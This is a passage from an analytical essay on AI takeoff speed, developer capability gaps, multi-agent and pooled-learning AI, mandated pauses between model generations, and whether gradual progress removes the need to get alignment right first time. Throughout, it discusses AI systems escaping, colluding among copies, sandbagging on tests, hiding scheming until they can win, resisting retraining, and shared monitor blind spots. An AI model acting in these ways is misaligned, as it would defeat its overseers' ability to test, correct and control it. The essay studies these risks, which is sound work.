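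Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about Eurisko, a self-modifying program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that soon ran out of improvements. Lenat concluded that it knew too little, and Hanson agreed. Yudkowsky pointed out that Lenat had since spent fifteen years putting knowledge into another system, Cyc, without any takeoff. Both turned out to be partly right. Language models needed an enormous amount of knowledge, as Hanson expected, but they acquired it through one general learning method, without anyone building thousands of modules by hand.

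### The gap between developers in 2026

If Hanson is right, no developer should stay far ahead of the others for long. The leading laboratories were close in capability in late 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. If 4.5 points correspond to one doubling of effective compute, Google's three-point gap corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in effective compute.

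In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) showed OpenAI matching that score about two weeks later. Which company leads also depends on the subject. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) found Astra ahead in mathematics but three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, which is probably more useful than mathematics for improving AI.

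Followers are not far behind either. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score as each open-weight model. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag hasn't clearly grown or shrunk over the years. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 in 2025.

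Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of about 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, which would make followers look better than they are.

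The lag is also longer for some of the most dangerous abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later found that the lag for the best open model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was near the low end of that range.

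All these figures could understate how far ahead the leaders are. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a company whose AI was improving itself would have good reason to keep its best model private.

Even so, the evidence fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. The leading companies keep much of their research secret, but none has pulled far ahead. Hanson's picture of thousands of contributors fits less well, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

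The short lags may also depend on employees changing jobs, which is how secrets leak in Hanson's account. AI systems that do research would not leave for a competitor, so a laboratory that automated its research could become much better at keeping secrets. Its rivals could still study its products, rediscover its ideas or steal its models, but they would lose one of the main ways they now catch up.

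### What a lag is worth

As in Solomonoff's example, we can't infer much about a gap in ability from a lag in months unless we also know how fast AI is improving. If a follower is L months behind and capability doubles every D months, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable.

| Time for capability to double | Gap with a three-month lag | Gap with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
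| 6 months | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |
| 3 months | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 1 month | 8-fold | 64-fold |

A follower that stays six months behind the leader has half the leader's capability if capability doubles every six months, but only one sixty-fourth if it doubles every month. Suppose we measure capability by the length of the tasks an AI can do, and the follower's AI can do tasks that take a person 12 hours. The leader's AI can then do 24-hour tasks at the slower pace and 768-hour tasks, or more than four months of full-time work, at the faster one.

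Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed models, and that the length of tasks closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months. This implies that closed models can do tasks about 1.74 times as long. Open models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months, and would catch up in about 11 months if both rates continued. That projection is unreliable because followers can copy what leaders have already done, and copying gets harder as they catch up.

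Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points corresponds to about 3.4 times as much effective compute. If AI progress doubled in speed and open models stayed four months behind, the gap would be 16 points, or nearly 12 times as much effective compute. Hanson may be right that improvements spread within months, but a leader could still gain an overwhelming advantage if effective compute doubled many times in those months.

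### Several companies near the same threshold

As long as the gap between AIs is small, competition makes it harder for any one AI to gain a unilateral advantage, because AIs of similar strength could help people stop it. But the threshold remains, and several companies may cross it within months of one another. Each company, including those less careful than the leader, then has to make its own AI safe.

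Open-weight models make failures harder to reverse, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. On Raschka's figures, anyone with enough chips might be able to run a dangerous model about three months after the first company released one. If the leaders' AIs are safe, they might by then be strong enough to defend against weaker copies.

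Lessons carry over fairly well between companies that use similar methods. If one company's AI escapes and does limited damage, the others can check their own models for the same fault, as long as the first company tells them about it. In a true FOOM, nobody else would be close enough to learn from the mistake.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's prediction that the next big change in economic growth will last roughly a decade, which he thinks is enough time for ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal alignment problems. He bases the decade on past changes in how fast the world economy grew, but AI has already been improving much faster than the economy. Ordinary testing also depends on the system not deliberately behaving well to pass the tests.

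### Intelligence that comes from groups

A group of agents may be able to do things that none of its members can. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next leap in intelligence to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and to grow "like a city". They think the usual picture of one giant mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. In their view, earlier leaps came from new ways of living and working together, such as language and writing. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, so the system as a whole was more intelligent than the scribe.

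Their experimental evidence comes from single models. When models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason through a hard problem, they often produce something like a debate, in which different points of view question and correct one another. Strengthening this behavior made the models more accurate. It also increased during training that rewarded only correct answers.

This is good evidence that arguing helps with reasoning, but weak evidence that advanced AI won't act as one agent. All the voices in the debate come from the same model and help produce one answer, just as a person can argue with themselves and then take a single action. The historical examples, such as cities, have a similar weakness, because an army is also a group and can act as one agent.

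Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe in more detail how general intelligence could emerge from agents that each lack it. They call the result a "patchwork AGI". In their example, one agent can't produce a financial report alone, so it asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends, then combines the results. With enough such specialists, and standard ways for them to find and pay one another, the network might eventually do everything people can.

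They expect economics to push in this direction, because a leading model is too expensive for most tasks and a cheap specialist is often good enough. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on leading models, or almost 2 billion on cheaper ones.

The case for a patchwork has weakened in one respect. Tomašev and colleagues start by observing that single models have large gaps in their abilities, and they cite a limit of under three hours on the software tasks most models could complete. Mozilla puts the limit for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. A model that can do more by itself has less need for specialists, except to save money.

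A network of AI agents could cross a dangerous threshold without anyone building a new model. Tomašev and colleagues note that this might happen gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduces a better program for dividing work among existing agents. Every agent might have passed its safety tests months before. There might also be no clear moment when the network became an AGI, so the researchers propose watching the network itself for warning signs, such as groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information and stay together.

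A network of agents may be easier to control than a single model in some ways, because people can read messages between agents more easily than one model's reasoning. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade in a closed market, with firewalls between its parts and circuit breakers that halt all activity if it rises too fast. Agents would put down a deposit before taking on an important task and lose it if they misbehaved. But to stop a group, people would have to find every subtask its members had passed to other agents, and the group might do far more than people could check. Safety measures also take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones.

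### Do ten thousand copies count as many?

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations shows how much a group of AI agents can already do. About 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

Such a group may be much less varied than its size suggests. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial. Developers give copies of one general model different instructions, and most of the benefit comes from the copies working in parallel. Human groups also benefit from members knowing different things, and researchers don't yet know how far a group of near-identical AIs can benefit in this way.

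Statistics gives a rough idea of what similarity costs. Suppose n agents each estimate something and we take the average. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the average is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, ten agents are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and 10,000 agents are worth about 5. Adding more copies can never raise the figure above 5, because they keep making the same mistakes.

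Mistakes that copies share do less harm in mathematics, where only one agent has to find the missing step in a proof and a computer can check it. The mistakes waste time but don't spoil the result. They do more harm when a group decides something that nobody can check, such as whether a new model is safe to release, because ten thousand copies working on the question may provide only a few independent opinions.

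In a possible takeover, Carlsmith would count the copies as a single agent only if they share a goal. Testing one copy may not show whether they do, because that copy may behave differently in a group.

### Pooled learning

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested how work spread across the whole economy could still produce one extremely capable AI. Copies of a model would do different jobs, learn from them as people do, and merge what they had learned, so that a single AI would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel thought this AI might become superintelligent quite quickly, even if nobody found a better algorithm.

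If 100,000 copies of an AI worked around the clock, they would gain 2.4 million hours of experience a day, or about 1,200 years of full-time human work. Much of it would be repetitive, and the ten-thousandth copy to process an invoice would learn very little. But if one copy solved an unusual problem on Monday, all of them could know how to solve it on Tuesday. Human workers can't combine their memories, so each new doctor or engineer has to spend years learning what others already know.

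Genewein and colleagues describe a broader version of this process, which they call memetic self-improvement and compare to human culture. An AI produces a proof, a program or notes that save effort later. Other AIs use them, and developers can train the next model on them. AlphaZero improved in roughly this way while its basic design stayed the same, so AI can improve itself a great deal without rewriting its own code.

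Copies of an AI could pool what they learn by writing notes in a shared library, which is easy but leaves the model itself unchanged. The developer could also train the next version on records of the copies' work, which might take months. Or the developer could keep adjusting the model while people are using it. This would make the generation time very short, but Genewein and colleagues point out that today's models mostly stay fixed after training. A model that keeps learning can also lose old skills as it gains new ones.

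Companies may already be taking steps in this direction. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead of open-weight developers by training their models continuously on feedback from users. But slow feedback could stall this loop, as it could the software loop. A copy that drafts contracts may wait years before a dispute shows whether the wording was sound. Many customers would also refuse to let a supplier learn from their confidential work.

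Pooled learning reverses an important part of Hanson's argument. He expected a team that found an improvement to sell it, so that others could build on it. With pooled learning, improvements from thousands of workplaces would go to one developer. A better AI would attract more customers, whose use would give it more experience and improve it further. Independent users of an open-weight model would not get these pooled improvements unless they arranged to share what their copies learned.

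The result could be a single system past the threshold, even though it learned in a million places. An AI that learns on the job already has passwords, customers and control of machinery, whereas in a FOOM, an AI in a laboratory first has to find a way into the outside world. The developer could restore last month's version, but businesses might be unable to wait while the developer looked for the fault, and the AI might already have used its access.

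Lessons from earlier versions might not last long either. One copy might learn chemistry, another how to order supplies and a third how to win people's trust. No copy would be especially dangerous alone, but the merged model would have all these skills. A developer that merged the copies once a month could test each new version before release, but continuous merging would leave no finished version to test. People would have years of experience with such an AI in ordinary work, but perhaps only days of warning about a particular combination of skills.

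### Shared models and correlated failure

All three kinds of distribution lose much of their safety value if the AIs involved are too alike. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that if important institutions depend on the same models, they may fail together. For example, an otherwise unconnected bank, power company and army may all buy AI from the same supplier.

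Suppose a company uses three AI monitors to watch for sabotage, and each misses 10 percent of attempts. If the misses are independent, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. If instead half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, about 5 percent of attempts get past them all, which is fifty times as many. Tomašev and colleagues' system of layered defences therefore works only if the layers mostly fail for different reasons.

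Similarity among AIs can lower risk as well as raise it. Suppose ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of building an AI that turns against people. If the risks are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of the ten AIs does so, but almost no chance that all ten do. If the AIs are so alike that they succeed or fail together, the chance that any of them turns against people is only 5 percent, but then all of them do. Similarity is therefore safer if one bad AI is enough to take over, but more dangerous if people could have relied on nine good AIs to stop it.

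Shared models can therefore bring back the coordination and correlation advantages that Carlsmith describes. Copies of one model may find it easy to conspire, even without communicating, because each can predict fairly well what the others would do. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages, just by watching the market. AIs that check one another might similarly learn that none of them gains by reporting the others.

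They could also fail at the same time without planning to. A hostile message on a popular web page might fool every copy that read it. A supplier might send out an update with a hidden fault, and a million agents in different countries would change their behaviour on the same day. Each customer would see a routine update to one tool, but the supplier would be making a critical try with all the agents at once.

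Using models from different suppliers should reduce the danger, but by less if one developer trained its model on the output of another's model. A customer who wants real variety also has to use a second-best model for some of the work. Most customers have little reason to do this, because others get most of the benefit.

Open-weight models let institutions run different versions and make their own changes, and no supplier can alter every version at once. But if millions of users download the same model and hardly change it, they all share its faults, and nobody can send a correction to every copy.

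## A cycle with required waits between generations

The loops described so far run as fast as research, chips and money allow. Companies or governments could instead require a minimum time between generations, so that people can examine each new model before it helps build its successor.

Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious degree, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study those problems. Today's models can do both. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

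### What people have proposed

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, calls such preparation "building the brakes". He thinks the case for having the option to slow down is strong, even though nobody yet knows how often people will need it.

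In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Its newest element is a waiting period that would bar a company from using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to separate the routine help that AI has given for years, such as writing code to filter data, from "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build their successors without any human intervention or understanding.

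Under the rest of the plan, as Parekh summarises it, companies would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers could block releases and internal training, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Companies could proceed with models that crossed certain capability thresholds only if safety and security had improved to match.

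Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security work can continue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

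Without testing, a waiting period is only a delay. As Amodei words it, Anthropic's commitment ends on a set date regardless of what anyone finds.

Ord lists other ways to limit the loop: caps on how much capability can rise in a month, enforced pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on certain approaches to self-improvement. He especially wants laboratories to report generation times for pretraining (the main training run) and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks a computer can check. Without those figures, a regulator could not tell whether a 90-day wait would double the length of a cycle or make it ten times as long.

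Chan and colleagues, whose lead author works at the research centre GovAI, set three priorities for governments:

- Find out what is happening inside the companies. Firms would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI that a company uses only for its own research, or do not specify what it must report.
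- Develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. These could include limits on the capability gain in a given period, methods for checking that everyone complies, and the means to pause particular research jobs in a data centre.
- Prepare to adapt if an explosion happens anyway, with emergency plans, stronger checks on power and better defences against misuse, such as medical countermeasures against biological attacks.

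### What a wait does to growth

Suppose a generation takes 90 days and each model is twice as capable as the last. Counting a year as 360 days, four generations fit in a year and capability grows sixteenfold. If a required 90-day wait follows each generation, only two fit in a year and capability grows fourfold.

The effect depends on how long a generation would otherwise take. The table gives yearly growth if capability always doubles once per generation.

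| Wait | Growth if a generation takes 90 days | Growth if a generation takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 14 days | 11-fold | 290-fold |
| 60 days | 5-fold | 16-fold |
| 90 days | 4-fold | 8-fold |

A fixed wait between generations slows a fast loop much more than a slow one. Even if AI could design and train its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only four generations a year, and a 14-day wait about 25.

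### How a company could keep up its pace

The example assumes that research stops during the wait, but the proposed rule applies only to the new model. The company's staff and the previous model could keep working on better tools and scaffolds. If they achieved half a doubling during each 90-day wait, yearly growth would be eightfold instead of fourfold. A company could also overlap its generations, training one model while another waited. New models might then still appear every 90 days, but each would have been developed with help from an older, less capable AI.

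A company that can start only two generations a year also has a reason to attempt more in each. If every model were four times as capable as the last, growth would be back to sixteenfold a year, and each new model would differ more from the one people had studied. The caps on capability gains mentioned by Ord and by Chan et al. would prevent this. But regulators would need a reliable measure of capability, and an AI might deliberately do badly when tested.

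A series of small improvements could also avoid triggering the rule, if no model were "significantly" better than the one before. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait. If a model never stopped learning, there would be no point at which to start the wait.

The exemption for safety work leaves another gap. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably is alignment research, but it also makes the model a more useful researcher. Banning such work would defeat the purpose of the wait, since people want the extra time largely to do that work. Carlsmith considers this one of the trickiest problems in designing any slowdown. He also worries about overhangs, in which progress builds up during a slowdown and then reaches a society that has not adapted to it.

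### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has shown that a leading company can stop some of its most important work. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reported that the company had announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This pause covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

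OpenAI seems to have kept its place among the leaders despite both pauses, since by early December it had matched the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But both pauses were short, and the September one followed a specific failure, so they are weaker evidence that a company would wait 90 days after every model when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

Anthropic's latest delay is closer to that case. The company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and Amodei says no incident caused the decision. During the delay, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 additional staff are moving to safety and security work.

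Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Such a pause alone does not slow the loop, because the company's researchers can still use unreleased models.

### Rivals who do not wait

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A single 90-day wait could therefore erase a company's lead. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

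Anthropic has long resisted stopping training alone. Fortune (2026) quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone." In a June post quoted in *What's Happening Now*, the company also argued that a pause by one laboratory would change which laboratory led but would not bring about the wider deliberation that is missing.

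Carlsmith thinks people often make the problem look harder than it is by treating it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example with two countries, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if the first country wins the race to superintelligence, 60 percent if its rival wins, and 10 percent if both go slowly. The first country has a reason to race if its rival is racing, but if the rival is waiting, racing would raise the risk from 10 percent to 50 percent, which could easily outweigh the benefit of winning. Each side may therefore be willing to wait as long as it trusts the other to do so.

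This makes waits easier to agree on among companies that already take the risk seriously, but it doesn't help if one side thinks the danger is imaginary, since that side will race anyway. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI has echoed Amodei's call for guardrails. Carlsmith is also more hopeful about rules within one country, where a government can enforce them, than about agreements between countries.

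Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If American companies waited 90 days in every 180 and Chinese companies never waited, that lead would last one to two years. It might last longer, because followers who copy the leader slow down when the leader does, and the tighter chip export controls Amodei wants could also hold China back. But American companies couldn't keep waiting indefinitely without some agreement with China.

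### Regulatory capture, and the case for a halt

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), accusing established companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors. Karpf had asked in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), whether the industry should be allowed to police itself when Amodei's own company was winning the race.

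The charge is weaker against the waiting period than against the rest of the plan. Only companies at or near the frontier would have to wait, so a newcomer could catch up while they did. A rich company could more easily afford testing and embedded evaluators, but newcomers would not need them until they reached the frontier. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm from their carelessness, even if they have followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

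A more serious danger may come from whoever runs the system of waits. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. An agency free to lengthen the waits would have that power unless the law required it to treat all companies alike.

Other critics think waits are far from enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that people will lose control six generations after full self-improvement begins. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that loss by only 84 days. He compares the plan to driving slightly more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that Anthropic should stop even if nobody else does.

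The arithmetic is a fair criticism of Anthropic's commitment. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months over the same six generations, close to the year or two that Amodei thinks could make a large difference. But nobody knows whether there would be six generations, and Häggström himself suspects there might be far fewer.

Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the benefits are so large. He also believes that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard alignment is. Waits of a few months between models might be enough if developers need another year or two with models like today's, but not if they need decades.

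### What a wait changes about the first try

A required wait would help most in a FOOM where an AI became able to improve itself rapidly before it became able to take over. Its makers would have 60 or 90 days to study it at that point, and could correct it or refuse to let it continue. If the AI intended to corrupt its successors, the makers would also have a chance to catch it before it wrote any of the successors' code.

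A required wait would help much less after a sudden jump in capability, because the wait begins only when training ends. A model that could already take over would be dangerous during the wait, when the company could still be using it for safety research. Tests before and during training would have to address that case.

In either case, some model may still be the first whose misbehaviour nobody could reverse, and waiting 90 days would not make a mistake about that model easier to undo.

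Whether a single system crosses the threshold depends on which companies wait. If only the leader waits, its rivals catch up, and several companies may approach the threshold together, including some that have examined their models less carefully. If every company waits, the leader can stay ahead, but a three-month lead gives it a smaller advantage when progress is slower.

Lessons from one model should apply better to the next if people study each model for months and its successor is only modestly more capable. But they would still be studying each model in situations where it had no real chance to take over, and it might behave well for that reason.

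The clearest benefit of required waits is more time for warning. In the worked example, 90-day waits would make six generations take three years instead of eighteen months. Since much of this could happen inside companies, the public would benefit from the extra time only if evaluators were free to report what they saw.

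## Whether a gradual cycle removes the need to be right the first time

Waits between generations, human supervision and slow factory building would make AI progress more gradual. Many researchers think that gradual progress would turn alignment into ordinary engineering, in which developers release an imperfect system, see what goes wrong and fix it in the next one. Others think people would still reach an AI that they had to get right the first time, although they would reach it later and perhaps be better prepared. The two sides argued about this in 2025 after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which claims that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth.

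### The dispute over a sudden leap

Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of their book for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier objects that this relies on a second claim the book hardly defends, that today's AIs are so different from a superintelligence that studying them teaches nothing useful about it. That might be true if AI leapt from below human ability to far above it. But Collier thinks people get more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

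Recent history gives Collier some support, since AI has improved along fairly predictable curves. Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has already spent years there. Collier also finds it suspicious that his conclusions haven't changed since 2008, when he imagined programmers writing an AI by hand. She thinks the details matter because they lead to different policies. The book proposes banning anyone from owning more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, which makes more sense if the danger is a single AI that no other system could restrain.

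Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), which refers to the book by its initials. Harms considers FOOM fairly likely but denies that the book's argument depends on it. In the book's fictional scenario, the AI can't improve itself much until it has disempowered humanity, and Harms says the authors chose this deliberately. Continuous progress can also be fast. *AI 2027* extrapolated existing trends and still arrived at an intelligence explosion.

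Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid spotted so late that there is time for only one mission to deflect it. Engineers have built many spacecraft, and much of what they know would apply, but they couldn't try again after a miss. Harms agrees that going slowly helps and that people should study weaker AIs. But if a weak AI tries to take over and fails, people have learned from an easier problem and still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

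Collier originally wrote that an intelligence explosion was "load-bearing for everything that follows" in the book. In her reply to Harms, she agreed that this was inaccurate, and the published review now refers to fast takeoff instead. She still thinks the book's argument depends on a radical discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones. Her main evidence is the book's story, in which a company leaves an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and Sable works out how to escape.

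Another participant answered that Sable's thoughts are not new. The book mentions that AIs had considered ways to avoid retraining as early as 2024, and Sable succeeds where they failed because engineers have made three technical advances. Real models have improved about that much in one generation. Collier replied that if Sable only does more effectively what earlier models tried to do, what people learned from containing those models should help them contain Sable. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the help would be enough.

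The dispute is partly about how certain it is that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Collier would accept that the chance is unacceptably high, and Harms concedes that the book doesn't prove it would happen. Collier also doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could take over. Biologists told her that the engineered organisms in takeover stories would probably take many rounds of slow laboratory experiments. She expects a period with a wide range of AIs that surpass human experts but can't defeat humanity alone, and thinks the outcome would depend on how people responded during it.

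### Power without a decisive moment

A commenter on Harms's essay made a stronger case for learning through trial and error. The commenter accepts that a mistake would be permanent in a FOOM, but without one expects AIs to take on more responsibility in successive waves. No single release would then have to be perfect, because developers could watch each one fail and correct the next.

The commenter compares this to genetic engineering. Suppose the technology for enhancing children keeps improving until enhanced people are smarter, stronger and healthier than everyone else. They would get better jobs, rise in companies and governments, and own a growing share of the world's wealth. Eventually they could seize power by force, but they would probably never need to. Nobody could name a year when somebody built "the superhuman" and had to get it right.

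Other participants replied that a critical try depends on people losing control of AI, not on AI reaching some level of intelligence. The commenter is therefore predicting that people will keep enough power over AI to contain every failure, however capable it becomes. Somebody who doubts this could still be optimistic, because earlier AIs might help people learn enough to get a critical try right.

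The example of enhanced humans shows that power can change hands without a single decisive day, but not that anyone could take it back. Once enhanced people ran most institutions, everyone else would depend on their goodwill. That might be tolerable, since ordinary parents would have raised the first of them and passed on many of their own values. Alignment research is trying to determine whether AIs would have similar goodwill.

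### How small changes could produce a sudden failure

Several other reviewers also felt the book assumed a leap without explaining it. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects their objections. MacAskill expects people to align an AI slightly below human level, then use it to help align the next one, and so on. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, asks why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and those past the point of no return.

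The best argument that a gradual cycle doesn't remove this need is that an AI's situation can change abruptly even if its abilities don't. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that an AI people can safely test operates "under a different regime" from one that could kill them. The first version able to take over might be only slightly more capable than the one before it, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that behaves well until it can conceal everything. That version would also be the first real test of whether the developers could detect scheming.

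This requires the AI to want power, hide that it does and recognise when it could win. Another participant in the same discussion points out that disaster is nearly certain only if each step in such an argument is well over 90 percent likely. Five independent steps that are each 90 percent likely have only a 59 percent chance of all being true. This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's confidence, but a 59 percent chance of disaster would still be worrying.

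Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, asks whether people would have found the same problems in weaker models if they had looked harder. An AI that became capable gradually might go through a stage when it schemed badly and got caught, but it might also notice that it was bad at scheming and wait. If developers look for clumsy attempts and find none, they can't be sure whether the AI is aligned or waiting.

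Even if Christiano is right that people will learn a great deal before the first critical try, they may still have to get that try right. The disagreement is about whether lessons from weaker systems will still apply to stronger ones, whether people will catch failures early enough to undo them, and whether they will then act on them.

### Twenty releases or one

Releasing AI in smaller steps gives people more chances to learn, but also more chances to fail. If a company releases one very powerful AI with a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw, and nobody can recover from the flaw, the risk of disaster is 10 percent.

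Now suppose the company reaches the same level through twenty releases. Each has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw, and developers catch 95 percent of these flaws in time to undo the damage. Assume also that the releases are independent, so a flaw or a missed flaw in one says nothing about the others. Each release then has a 0.5 percent chance of disaster (0.1 × 0.05), and the total risk is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^20 ≈ 9.5 percent

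On average, the developers would find and fix about two flaws along the way, which might convince them that their methods were working. But their total risk would be almost the same as with a single release.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes some of them and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Assumption | Total risk |
|---|---|
| All twenty releases are independent, and developers catch 95 percent of flaws | 9.5% |
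| Only the last five releases are powerful enough to cause a disaster | 2.5% |
| Only the last five are powerful enough, but any missed flaw passes to all later releases and stays hidden | 9.5% |
| Either every release has the same flaw or none does, and developers remove it for good when they first catch it | 0.5% |
| Either every release has the same flaw or none does, and it returns each time despite being caught before | 6.4% |
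| Developers catch only 80 percent of flaws | 33% |
| Developers catch 95 percent of flaws in the first release, and two percentage points fewer in each later one | 39% |

The basic example overstates the risk of gradual progress, because early releases would probably be too weak to cause an irreversible disaster. If only the last five of the twenty releases could cause one, the total risk falls to 2.5 percent. A single large step would also be more likely to contain a serious flaw than any one of the twenty small steps.

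Inherited flaws can cancel the benefit of starting with weak AIs. For example, a model might pick up a flaw from training data that its predecessor wrote. If developers had an independent 95 percent chance of catching the flaw in each later release, inheritance would hardly matter, because few flaws would survive several rounds of testing. But if tests that miss the flaw once always miss it, it can pass from a harmless early model to one powerful enough for the flaw to be fatal.

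Flaws that occur together don't necessarily raise the total risk. If all twenty models share a flaw, discovering it once can lead to a fix for all of them. If developers patch only the current model, they have to catch the flaw all twenty times, which they would manage only 36 percent of the time. Even then, the total risk is lower than if the flaws were independent, because there is a 90 percent chance that none of the models has the flaw.

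If each of the twenty releases has a 0.5 percent chance of disaster, the total risk cannot exceed twenty times that, or 10 percent, however the risks are correlated. The larger danger is that the 0.5 percent figure is wrong. Developers can estimate how often they catch flaws only from flaws they eventually found or planted themselves. If more capable AIs hide their flaws better, a record of catching 95 percent of flaws in early models could be very misleading about the risk from later ones.

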